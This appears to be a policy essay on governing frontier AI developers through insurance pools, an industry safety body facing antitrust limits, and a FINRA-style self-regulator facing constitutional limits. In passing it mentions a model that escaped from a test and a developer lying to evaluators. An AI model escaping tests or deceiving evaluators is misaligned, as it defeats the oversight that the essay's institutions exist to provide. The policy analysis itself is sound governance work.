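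The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up that launched in July 2025, comes closest to the combination of INPO and NEIL. It publishes a safety standard for AI agents, has auditors test products against it and offers insurance to companies that pass. NBC News reported that its policies covered up to $50 million. In *Underwriting Superintelligence* (2025), its founders Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang argue that standards, audits and insurance reinforce one another. An insurer loses money if its auditors are lenient, which makes this arrangement more promising than having developers hire their own auditors. But the incentive works only if the company that pays the claims also controls the audits.

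Other insurers have been trying to exclude AI liabilities from their coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet.

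Insurers worry most about many customers having the same accident at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay less than $20 million in 99 years out of 100. If all the customers use the same model, and a single flaw hits either all of them or none, the expected payment is still $10 million a year, but once in a hundred years the insurer will owe $1 billion. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once.

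### Could frontier developers insure one another?

A mutual for frontier developers would have very few members. In the earlier example, if every firm spends on safety, each pays a premium of 7.5 to insure the full 750 of losses. A mutual of 95 such firms would collect about 713 a year, so one accident would use up little more than a year's premiums. With only three members, the number of companies founding SAFA, it would collect 22.5 a year and need 33 years of premiums to cover one accident. The three could instead agree to pay after an accident, but each would owe 250, almost as much as its own accident would have cost it.

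Even NEIL's risks are rather concentrated. Weiss Ratings calculates that the largest single risk equals 43.1% of NEIL's capital and calls this excessive, although AM Best rates the company's financial strength as excellent. Weiss also reports that common stock makes up 56.3% of NEIL's investments. Holding that much stock would be dangerous for an AI mutual, because technology companies account for so much of the stock market that a major AI accident could shrink the mutual's investments just as claims arrived.

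AI insurers also have no record of catastrophic losses to base prices on. As defenders of the idea point out, nuclear insurers began with almost no data either. When Congress passed Price-Anderson in September 1957, the first full-scale American nuclear power plant was still three months from producing electricity. Private insurers nevertheless offered $60 million of liability cover per plant, and have since raised this to $500 million.

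But the government, not the insurers, took on the larger risk. It promised another $500 million per accident until the early 1980s, when there were enough reactors to share the cost. Reactors also change slowly, so an insurer can still learn something from a plant's ten-year-old record. An AI insurer with ten years of claims would mostly have data on models that nobody uses any more.

The worst harms would exceed any insurer's capital. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that the Covid pandemic would cost the United States $16 trillion. American property and liability insurers together have roughly $1 trillion in capital. If a model helped someone start a comparable pandemic, its developer's policy would pay for a negligible part of the damage, and the premium would reflect only that part.

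For smaller accidents, the leading developers may be too rich to need insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of coverage for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the time, so the policy could not have affected its behavior much. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books was five times that amount of coverage. Both companies had considered using their investors' money to pay claims.

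The oil spill commission found that only a handful of companies could pay for a major offshore accident themselves. BP, which had one, was among them. When Congress considered raising the $75 million cap on damages, smaller companies objected that they could not afford the premiums, and the effort stalled. Start-ups would raise the same objection to a rule that forced every AI developer to buy a large policy, while the richest companies would hardly notice the cost.

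Several academics would make insurance compulsory. Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) draws on the nuclear precedent to propose that frontier developers carry insurance for catastrophes and be liable for them up to a limit, whether or not they were careless. Trout expects insurers to model the risks, monitor developers and even lobby for stricter regulation. For losses that no insurer could pay, he proposes in a companion paper that the government act as the insurer and charge each developer a fee based on its risk, which experts would estimate in surveys. Law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) would combine compulsory insurance with punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked an uninsurable one. The developer would then pay for some of the risk of a catastrophe before one happened.

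Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are skeptical. Their paper *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) argues that insurance against cyberattacks has done little to improve companies' security. Cyber insurers compete for customers, so one that demands expensive precautions can lose business to one that doesn't. NEIL doesn't have this problem because it has practically no competitors. This suggests that a single compulsory mutual would be stricter than a market of AI insurers, though it would also give its members more power over newcomers.

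A pool like Price-Anderson's looks more practical for frontier AI than an ordinary mutual, because nobody has to calculate a premium in advance. To match the $15 billion that reactor owners would share, the five frontier developers that signed the White House accord would each have to promise $3 billion. Companies that spend tens of billions on computing could afford this. The pool would also give developers a financial stake in each other's safety. A rival's accident currently costs a developer little and may even bring it customers, but with $3 billion at stake, OpenAI would want to know how well Anthropic and Meta test their models.

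The developers would not set up such a pool voluntarily, and it would need a way to collect from a company that had just suffered a disaster. Reactor owners must show the NRC every year that they could pay, for example with a letter of credit. If an owner defaults, the NRC can pay in its place, recover the money from its property and suspend its license. No American agency has comparable powers over an AI developer.

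## Antitrust law and the danger of an incumbents' cartel

The three companies founding SAFA sell competing products, and they would be agreeing on how to test them and perhaps on when to release them. Such agreements draw scrutiny under American antitrust law because rivals who meet to discuss safety can also agree to raise prices, shut out a newcomer or compete less with one another.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

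Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains trade a little, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. They condemn a few kinds of agreement *per se*, without considering why the companies made them. The best-known kind is price-fixing, and *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that agreements to limit output are also condemned *per se*. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

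The choice between the per se rule and the rule of reason often decides the case. In a per se case, the plaintiff mainly has to prove that the companies agreed. Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff also has to show that the agreement harmed competition, which is expensive to do, and plaintiffs often fail. Companies that lose to a private plaintiff pay three times the damage they caused.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not apply to a company that acts alone. OpenAI can hold back a dangerous model for as long as it likes, but it runs a legal risk if its reason for doing so is a promise from Google to do the same.

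### Five cases about industry bodies

Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas, did not belong to the New York Stock Exchange but relied on private telephone lines to firms that did. In 1959 the exchange told those firms to disconnect him and refused to explain why. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held that this would ordinarily be an illegal boycott. Congress had given exchanges a duty to police their members, but that duty could excuse only the restraints on competition needed to carry it out. Denying Silver notice, reasons and a hearing did not help the exchange perform that duty.

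The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided in favor of competition, so an industry could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was unsafe. An AI company that defended a joint slowdown by saying that racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

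Courts treat technical standards more leniently, but competitors can abuse them. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes a safety code for boilers. In the early 1970s a company called Hydrolevel sold a device that shut off a boiler when its water ran low. An executive of its main competitor was vice-chairman of the society's committee that interpreted the code's rules on such devices. He helped draft a question to the society about devices like Hydrolevel's, and the committee's chairman wrote an unfavorable answer. The competitor's salesmen used the answer to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product violated the code. In *Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society itself liable, although it had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it.

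In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had tried to keep plastic conduit out of the National Fire Protection Association's model electrical code. They spent more than $100,000 to send 230 people to the association's annual meeting, which voted 394 to 390 against approving plastic conduit. Because many states and cities adopt the code as law, the steel companies claimed the antitrust immunity that covers lobbying the government. The Supreme Court refused because they had influenced a private association whose voters had money at stake. It also indicated that courts should judge private standards under the rule of reason if fair procedures keep interested members from biasing them.

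In *North Carolina Dental* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected a state dental board's claim that, as a state agency, it was immune from antitrust law. Six of the board's eight members were practicing dentists, and it had sent at least 47 letters telling people who were not dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Court held that a board controlled by active members of the profession it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions and be able to veto or change them.

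That rule applies to state bodies. For federally supervised bodies, courts ask whether antitrust law would conflict with the agency's work. In 1975, the Supreme Court let stock exchanges keep their fixed commissions because the SEC had the power to review them and was using it. SAFA could not rely on either kind of immunity because it has no government supervisor. Thomas's proposed SRO would be much safer, since a federal agency would have to approve every rule.

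### The Nasdaq dealers

FINRA's predecessor, NASD, missed a pricing scheme among its own members that two academics found in public data.

A dealer buys shares at one price, the bid, sells them at a slightly higher one, the ask, and keeps the difference, called the spread. In the early 1990s dealers generally quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, so competition could push the spread on a busy share down to 12.5 cents. William Christie and Paul Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, studied 100 of the most actively traded Nasdaq shares in 1991. For 70 of them, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in an odd eighth, such as 1/8 or 3/8. Using only even eighths makes the smallest possible spread

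$$\frac{2}{8} \text{ of a dollar} = 25 \text{ cents}.$$

An investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares would pay the dealers $250 instead of $125. Similar shares on the New York and American exchanges traded at both odd and even eighths of a dollar.

Newspapers reported the finding on May 26 and 27, 1994. On May 27, dealers in Microsoft, Amgen and Cisco began to use odd eighths, and spreads on those shares fell by nearly half. Sanford Grossman, Merton Miller and colleagues (1997) objected that traders in many markets favor round numbers without colluding. They were right that a pattern in prices does not prove an agreement, but a harmless habit would probably not have changed within a day of being reported.

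The Justice Department sued 24 dealers in July 1996 after listening to recordings of their telephone calls. It alleged that when a trader narrowed a spread, colleagues called to complain and sometimes refused to deal with that trader. The firms settled without paying a fine and agreed to record and review a sample of their traders' calls. In January 1999 the SEC imposed penalties totaling about $26 million on 28 firms and 51 individuals. The dealers also paid about $1 billion to settle a class action by investors.

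The SEC also censured NASD in August 1996. It found that by 1990 NASD had known of evidence of the pricing convention but had not investigated it properly. The SEC concluded that dealers had too much influence over NASD's rules and discipline, and that NASD had been quicker to pursue small firms that annoyed the dealers by trading rapidly against their outdated quotes. NASD settled without admitting the findings and promised to spend another $100 million over five years on supervising the market.

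The Nasdaq dealers used peer pressure to enforce their convention of charging customers more, just as the nuclear utilities in INPO used it to push one another to spend more on safety. Christie and Schultz could detect the convention because every quote was public. If AI companies secretly agreed to hold back their best models, outsiders would have no comparable data to examine.

### Four things an AI body might do

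Sharing reports of safety incidents carries the least antitrust risk. A company that learns how a rival's model escaped from a test can fix the same weakness in its own model, and nobody has to produce less or charge more. The reports should leave out prices, customers and release dates, which the self-regulatory body's staff could remove before passing the reports on.

AI developers have nevertheless been very cautious. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified about distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a rival's model. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, antitrust concerns had made the Forum's members careful even about discussing how to detect distillation, and they had not discussed how to counter it. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) suggests that similar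 worries may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic limited their 2025 tests of each other's models to public ones.

Setting a common test is also fairly safe if the procedure is open. Under *Allied Tube*, a body is on safer ground if it publishes drafts, lets outsiders comment and prevents any one group from controlling the vote. SAFA has only three founders, so they could outvote everyone else without packing a meeting. To avoid the problem in *Hydrolevel*, SAFA should also keep its members' employees from deciding whether a rival's safeguards meet the standard.

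Refusing to certify a rival is riskier. A refusal does little damage if customers can easily ignore the certificate, but if cloud companies or large customers agree to use only certified models, it could put a developer out of business, and a court might see a boycott like the one in *Silver*. SAFA would need published criteria, written reasons for each refusal and an appeal to people who do not work for the rejected company's competitors. These protections would help SAFA in court but would not make it immune from antitrust liability.

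An agreement to delay training or release is the most dangerous of the four, because it limits output directly. Felstead discusses a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which a developer whose model fails a test pauses work on it, and the others pause work on similar models until someone has fixed the problem. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small, but there is little reason to expect any of them to do it. If the companies sign an agreement, they risk per se condemnation. If each instead signs a separate contract with the same auditor, they have a better defense, although one company's failed test still stops the others' work.

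For a pause to work, companies need to promise to stop, check that the others have stopped and punish those that have not. All of this would make the pause look like a conspiracy and help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

Agreeing now on a possible later pause would not avoid the antitrust problem. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many people who signed a July letter about slowing AI did not want a pause, and that the companies were seeking the option of one. But competitors that agree in advance on what would trigger a pause have already made an agreement. Just Security warns that even a shared promise to give the government more than 30 days to test each model before release could count as limiting output.

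Four AI companies faced an antitrust suit soon after their chief executives spoke in favor of a slowdown in September. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on September 21 that the suit accused them of coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and executives' praise for one another's public statements is rather weak evidence of one. Even so, lawyers at AI companies would notice how little it took to prompt a lawsuit.

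### The cartel charge

Cohere's Aidan Gomez made his "cartel" accusation on September 13, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown. Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them, who gets to take part and "whose interests the rules are protecting", according to The Straits Times. Two days later, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), raised a similar concern about companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought they wanted barriers that would "insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

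The companies argue that safety requires them to act together, because a developer that paused alone would lose its lead. Hassabis has argued that a standards body needs substantial industry money to hire good people and pay for computing. These are good reasons to have a joint body, but they don't settle Gomez's question of who should write its rules. Hassabis partly addresses that question by proposing to give independent experts and open-source developers a role on the board.

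A joint slowdown could also be very profitable. Suppose three developers each spend money every year on a better model, mainly to stop customers from moving to the other two. If all three stop, each keeps its customers and saves the money, while the customers lose the better models. The same agreement might prevent a disaster, so the profit does not prove bad faith. But the profit gives the companies a reason to exaggerate the danger and keep the pause going too long. A delay that follows a failed test, ends on a fixed date and depends on an outside evaluator would be easier to trust.

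Outsiders would make a commercial cartel hard to sustain. Meta and the Chinese developers could keep improving their models and take the members' customers, unless the members also persuaded governments to restrict the outsiders. In August, Ferguson himself said that competition among model developers looked healthy and pointed to their almost weekly releases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). The combination that alarmed him, an exemption for the companies and binding rules for everyone else, would therefore make the charge of a cartel much more plausible.

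Rules can also protect established companies because complying with them has fixed costs, which are a heavier burden on small firms. Thomas thinks the cost of taking part would be trivial beside the cost of frontier computing, but he gives no figures. If compliance took 20 specialists, each paid the $1 million a year that he assumes for a good AI engineer, it would cost $20 million a year, or 0.1% of a $20 billion annual computing budget.

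A smaller developer would find it more expensive. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ an hour. If it rents for $2 an hour, a training run at Thomas's threshold of 10²⁶ operations costs

$$\frac{10^{26}}{1.44 \times 10^{18}} \times \$2 \approx \$139 \text{ million}.$$

The compliance team would add about 14% to that. For a model like Kimi K2.5, which needed about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, the final training run would cost about $8 million, and the compliance team would cost two and a half times as much. These percentages overstate the burden because developers also pay for staff and failed experiments, but Thomas's claim is still true only of the largest companies.

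Thomas's threshold would exempt a developer as efficient as the maker of Kimi, but the capability test he eventually wants to replace it with would not. The body could reduce the burden by paying for the tests itself and charging members according to how much computing they use. Long waits for approval would be harder to fix, and they would hurt a start-up with only one model more than Google, which has many other products to sell in the meantime.

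### Ways to get legal protection

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies can already do more joint safety work under antitrust law than the debate over an exemption suggests. The table compares three existing routes for this work with the exemption Congress is considering.

| Route | Could it cover a joint delay? | Protection against private lawsuits |
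|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Only if the Justice Department agrees | None |
| Standards-development statute | No | Lower damages, for the standards body only |
| Agreement under the Defense Production Act | Perhaps | A defense for approved actions |
| Proposed exemption | Yes, after notice to the Justice Department | A defense that the companies must prove |

Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department, which says in a *business review letter* whether it currently intends to sue. This suits a written testing standard or an incident-reporting system. But the process often takes months, according to Just Security, so it is too slow for an urgent threat. The letter also does not bind customers or state attorneys general, who can still sue. In the Nasdaq case, customers recovered about 40 times the amount of the SEC's penalties.

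The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 requires courts to apply the rule of reason to bodies that develop voluntary standards through an open and balanced process with a right of appeal. A body that notifies the government in time pays only actual damages, not triple, if it loses a lawsuit. The act would suit SAFA's work on tests, and it also covers checking products against a standard. But it protects only the body, not the companies taking part, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would remain fully exposed to antitrust liability. Felstead would amend the related statute on joint research, which excludes agreements to restrict output, to allow short pauses after specific safety failures.

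Thomas's route for starting an SRO before Congress acts, a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, requires a national defense purpose. The companies get a defense against antitrust claims for what they do under the agreement, but the attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive agreement would achieve the purpose. The government used this power in April 2026, when the Justice Department approved an updated agreement among nuclear fuel companies (*Antitrust Division Approves Department of Energy Defense Production Act Consortium’s Updated Voluntary*). Those companies are trying to produce more fuel, however, and an agreement to produce less AI would be harder to justify.

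Only Congress can grant a full exemption. In July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed one in the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The bill would let companies share information about serious AI risks, including weapons, attacks on infrastructure and loss of control. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the training or release of AI, as long as they first told the Justice Department which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict. In court, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of their action had another purpose. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the risks overall.

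A Just Security article written by people who advised the bill's sponsors considers abuse highly unlikely, which seems too confident. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department of a delay but would not need its approval, and the bill sets no maximum length for delays. The notice would also be secret, so a competitor like Cohere could not read what the others had agreed. The bill's list of conduct it does not permit, such as boycotts and dividing up markets, applies only to information sharing, not to joint delays. Requiring approval, an end date and a public summary would fix most of these problems without preventing a real emergency pause.

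Google endorsed the bill, according to Senator Banks's office (2026). Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had also secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill earlier in the year. Hanley and Rao (2026), however, call the companies' request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted the government to issue guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards.

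The government's position in 2026 was mixed. The Justice Department and the FTC had withdrawn their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, over Ferguson's dissent. In February 2026 they sought public comment on possible replacements, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). But when AI companies asked for a broad exemption to allow a joint slowdown, the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Ferguson's remarks in September were milder, and he said they were only his personal opinion.

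New guidelines would probably be enough for incident reports and common tests. But after the two agencies published a similar statement on cybersecurity in 2014, Congress still had to pass a law the next year to reassure companies that feared private lawsuits. For a slowdown, Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop when their models reach specified danger thresholds. The companies would then be obeying the government and would not need an agreement with one another. The law would also apply to Meta and Cohere, which an agreement among SAFA's three founders could not bind.

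## Whether a private body can hold government power

Congress could deal with both the outsiders and the antitrust risk by making SAFA's rules binding on every frontier developer. But the Constitution limits how much government power Congress can give a private organization. This limit, called the *private nondelegation doctrine*, affects almost everything a "FINRA for AI" would do.

### Two coal cases

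In 1935 Congress tried to stabilize the coal industry by letting most of the industry set rules for the rest. If companies that mined more than two-thirds of the country's coal agreed on maximum working hours with representatives of more than half the miners, every other company had to follow the same limits. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), calling it "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". The large companies had no duty to be impartial, and their interests often conflicted with those of the competitors they were regulating.

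Congress tried again in 1937. This time, boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld the new law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards "function subordinately" to the commission, which set the prices and supervised the boards' work. Courts still allow a private body to help an agency regulate, provided the agency keeps authority over it.

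INPO mostly avoids the problem because it holds no government power. Utilities agree to its evaluations when they join, they may resign, and only the NRC can close a plant. A utility that resigns could lose its insurance, but the insurer is private too. INPO comes closest to government power when it accredits training programs, but the NRC has its own training rule and checks every year that INPO's process still satisfies it.

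As a voluntary club, SAFA would face similarly little legal risk. But if Congress made its rules binding on Meta and Cohere without a supervising agency, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would be in much the same position as the large coal companies of 1935.

### The horse-racing cases

The best recent test of the doctrine involves the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private nonprofit corporation. In 2020 Congress gave it the power to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety, under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Congress modeled the law on the one that governs FINRA but did not give the FTC the SEC's power to rewrite rules. The FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the law, even one it thought unwise. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it could not question the racing authority's view.

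In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that this made the FTC subordinate to the private body, when the Constitution requires the reverse. Congress amended the law within weeks so that the FTC could "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules. Every appeals court that has considered the amended law has accepted its system for making rules, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), but the courts disagree about enforcement.

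| Date | Court | Rulemaking | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Fifth Circuit | Struck down | Not considered |
| March 2023, after the amendment | Sixth Circuit | Upheld | Upheld |
| July 2024 | Fifth Circuit | Upheld | Struck down |
| September 2024 | Eighth Circuit | Upheld | Upheld |
| June 2025 | Supreme Court | Sent back | Sent back |
| December 2025 | Sixth Circuit | Upheld | Upheld |
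| June 2026 | Fifth Circuit | Upheld | Struck down |

The racing authority and a private contractor that enforces its doping rules can investigate people, demand records, search stables and impose fines without asking the FTC. The racing authority can also sue for a court order against a suspected violator. An administrative law judge and then the FTC may review a penalty from scratch, but only after the private bodies have imposed it.

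The Sixth Circuit thought this was enough supervision, partly because the FTC could use its new power to write rules that restrict searches or give suspects more protection. The challengers wanted the court to strike down the enforcement system in all cases, so they had to show that no version of it could be valid.

The Fifth Circuit disagreed. Judge Duncan (2026) writes in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* that by the time the FTC reviews a fine, the private bodies have already investigated, searched and charged someone. If the accused settles, the FTC may never review the case. Duncan compares this to a city that lets car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers, with the mayor reviewing the fines. The enthusiasts would clearly be the ones enforcing the speed limit. He also thinks the FTC could not fix the problem with a rule requiring its approval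 in advance, because Congress gave these powers to the racing authority and an agency cannot rewrite a statute.

One of Duncan's examples is a veterinarian who had left two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer. Private investigators searched the trailer, and he received a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban. The administrative law judge accepted that the vet had forgotten about the buckets but upheld the decision, and the FTC declined to hear a further appeal.

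Such appeals are rare. Texas, which joined the suit against the racing authority, told the Supreme Court in 2024 that the authority had issued more than 2,000 safety rulings and taken more than 375 doping actions since July 2022. SCOTUSblog reported that the FTC's website showed an administrative law judge had reviewed penalties in 13 cases, or about one in 180. Many of the other cases were probably minor, but the figures support Duncan's point that the private body makes most of the decisions that matter.

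The Supreme Court put the Fifth Circuit's ruling on hold in October 2024. In June 2025 it told all three appeals courts to reconsider in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a decision about a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had hired a private company to make the financial projections that determine how much telecom companies pay into the fund. The Supreme Court allowed this because the FCC appointed the company's board, approved its budget and could revise its figures before they took effect.

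Neither the Fifth nor the Sixth Circuit changed its position. In *State of Oklahoma v. United States*, the Sixth Circuit found that the FTC, like the FCC, had the final say. Duncan replied that the FCC's contractor only gave advice, whereas the racing authority could act against people before any official had looked at the case. The Eighth Circuit had not yet ruled again in July 2026, when FBT Gibbons reviewed the cases.

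The racing authority is still operating in most states because the Fifth Circuit has suspended its own ruling. The states that lost in the Sixth Circuit have asked the Supreme Court to hear their case, and the federal government responded in August (Department of Justice, *Brief for the Federal Respondents*, 2026).

Duncan's argument is stronger for searches and lawsuits than for fines, because the FTC can reconsider fines from the beginning. Congress could write an AI law that satisfies both courts without having to guess which court's view will prevail.

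FINRA comes closer to satisfying the Fifth Circuit. Duncan points out that the SEC can investigate brokers itself, take over enforcement of FINRA's rules, remove its directors for cause and withdraw its official status. The FTC can do none of these things to the racing authority. But he gives no opinion on whether FINRA is constitutional, and notes that the older decisions in its favor did not consider whether a private body may hold the government's power to enforce the law.

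### Expulsion before review

FINRA's power to expel firms has since been challenged. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered the expulsion of Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, for misusing customers' money and charging them unreasonable fees. Alpine appealed within FINRA, and such an appeal normally postpones an expulsion. But the panel had also ordered Alpine to stop the misconduct at once. In 2023 FINRA accused the firm of violating that order thousands of times and began an expedited case, in which it could expel Alpine as soon as a hearing officer ruled.

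Alpine could have appealed to the SEC and asked it to suspend the expulsion in the meantime, but the SEC did not have to agree. Federal law bars most brokers from operating outside FINRA, so Alpine would probably have gone out of business before the SEC ruled, and winning the appeal would then have done it little good. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, held that Alpine would probably succeed in showing that expulsion before SEC review violated the private nondelegation doctrine. The court barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had reviewed the case or Alpine had let the deadline for an appeal pass.

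FINRA may still expel a firm, but only after the SEC has had a chance to review the decision. The ruling was preliminary, as Kevin Frazier notes in his Cato Institute article. The court let FINRA continue with the expedited hearing, though Judge Justin Walker, who dissented in part, would have stopped it. The court did not decide whether smaller penalties could take effect before SEC review, or whether FINRA's hearing officers must be appointed the way government officials are.

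### Who appoints the regulators

The Constitution's appointments clause requires the president to appoint senior federal officers with the Senate's consent. Congress can let the president, a court or the head of a department appoint lower-ranking ones. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA violates this clause because it enforces federal law without any properly appointed officers. Morgan is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which made the same argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. If he is right, Congress could not create a FINRA for AI, no matter how closely an agency supervised it.

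A Texas racetrack made a similar claim against the racing authority and lost, even in the Fifth Circuit. Duncan applied a test from a 1995 Supreme Court case about the passenger railroad Amtrak. A corporation counts as part of the government if the government created it by a special law, to pursue government objectives, and permanently keeps the power to appoint most of its directors. The racing authority's founders had incorporated it under Delaware law before Congress passed the act, and it chooses its own board. Duncan rejected the racetrack's proposal to look instead at how much power the directors have and how long they serve. A 2007 Justice Department opinion supports a similar approach, but Duncan thought only the Supreme Court could adopt it.

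Morgan's claim that FINRA is unconstitutional therefore goes further than the courts have so far, but it is not a fringe view. The law professor Alexander Volokh calls the separate private nondelegation doctrine a myth, yet in his brief in the horse-racing cases, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, he also objects that the people who run the racing authority were not politically appointed.

The Amtrak test gives Congress a reason to recognize a body that the industry has already set up, such as SAFA, instead of creating one. If Congress created the body and let the government choose most of the board, the directors would probably need formal appointments. Thomas suggests that the law could name the first independent directors or that a selection committee could choose them. Naming them in the law would be risky, because a court might decide that they were federal officers, whom Congress cannot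 appoint. A selection committee would be safer if most of its members came from outside the government.

### Juries and fines

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people have a right to a jury trial when the SEC seeks to fine them for fraud. The SEC had used its own judges to impose a $300,000 penalty on a hedge fund manager and his firm. The Court reasoned that the accusation closely resembled an ordinary fraud claim and that a fine is the kind of punishment that courts, not agencies, traditionally imposed.

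An AI developer accused of lying to evaluators could make the same argument. One accused of skipping a required test would have a weaker case, because no traditional legal claim covered that, and in 1977 the Supreme Court let an agency fine employers without a jury for breaking new workplace safety rules. The jury right is less of an obstacle to an order to hold back a model, because such an order is not a fine.

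It is unclear how far this right applies when a private body imposes the penalty. FBT Gibbons reports that people accused of doping violations have raised jury and due process claims, and that courts have let several of these cases proceed. The racing authority can answer that everyone who enters a race agrees to its procedures, but people who must agree to work may not have given up their rights voluntarily. AI developers could make the same argument if the law forced them to join. The supervising agency could avoid most of this dispute by seeking large fines in federal court.

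### The president's power to dismiss

*Trump v. Slaughter* concerned President Trump's dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC. Because of the decision, Thomas wants only the SRO's own board to be able to remove its members.

This conflicts with the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, because one of Duncan's objections to the racing authority is that only its own board can remove its directors. Courts might still uphold Thomas's plan, since it gives the supervising agency many other powers that the FTC lacks, including the power to punish the SRO and to act directly against developers. But it would be safer to let the agency remove a director for serious misconduct after a hearing, much as the SEC can at FINRA.

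The nondelegation doctrine also limits how independent the SRO can be. It requires an agency to make the final decisions on rules and penalties, and a president who can dismiss the agency's head has great influence over those decisions. Secure terms for board members would still protect the SRO's staff when they test a model and write up their findings. If the president wanted the model released despite those findings, the agency would have to overrule a finding the SRO had already recorded. This protection would be modest, but stronger if the law required the SRO to publish its findings.

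### Blocking a release

Under Thomas's plan, models would have to pass the SRO's safety evaluations before developers could deploy them. A developer that disputed a result would first go through a settlement process. If that failed, it could get a formal decision from the SRO and appeal to the SRO's board, then to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. Only the agency could impose substantial fines or suspend models already in use, but a failed test would keep a new model off the market before any government official had considered the case.

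This is quite close to the defect in *Alpine*. A developer can survive the delay of one model more easily than a brokerage can survive expulsion, so a court might accept a short wait. But if a model stays competitive for six months, a two-month appeal uses up a third of that time even if the developer wins, and a start-up with only one model might not survive the wait.

The remedy in *Alpine* would be dangerous for frontier AI. If a developer could release a model while its appeal was pending, the harm might happen before the agency ruled, and the developer could not recall a model whose weights were open. A brokerage that keeps operating for a few more months can also hurt its customers, but the SEC can still close it afterwards.

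It would be better for the SRO to report a failed test and for the agency to decide within a few days whether to issue a temporary order against release. The agency would then have perhaps 30 days to review the evidence afresh. Because a government official would have blocked the model, the developer could no longer complain that a private body had done it. This resembles *Consumers' Research*, where the private company's figures had no legal effect until the FCC accepted them.

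The FCC's rules treated a figure its contractor proposed as approved if the FCC did nothing for 14 days, and the Supreme Court still considered the FCC to be in control. An AI agency could therefore probably satisfy the Constitution by approving everything the SRO sent it. But to supervise the SRO properly, the agency would need enough engineers, computing power and access to models to repeat an important test.

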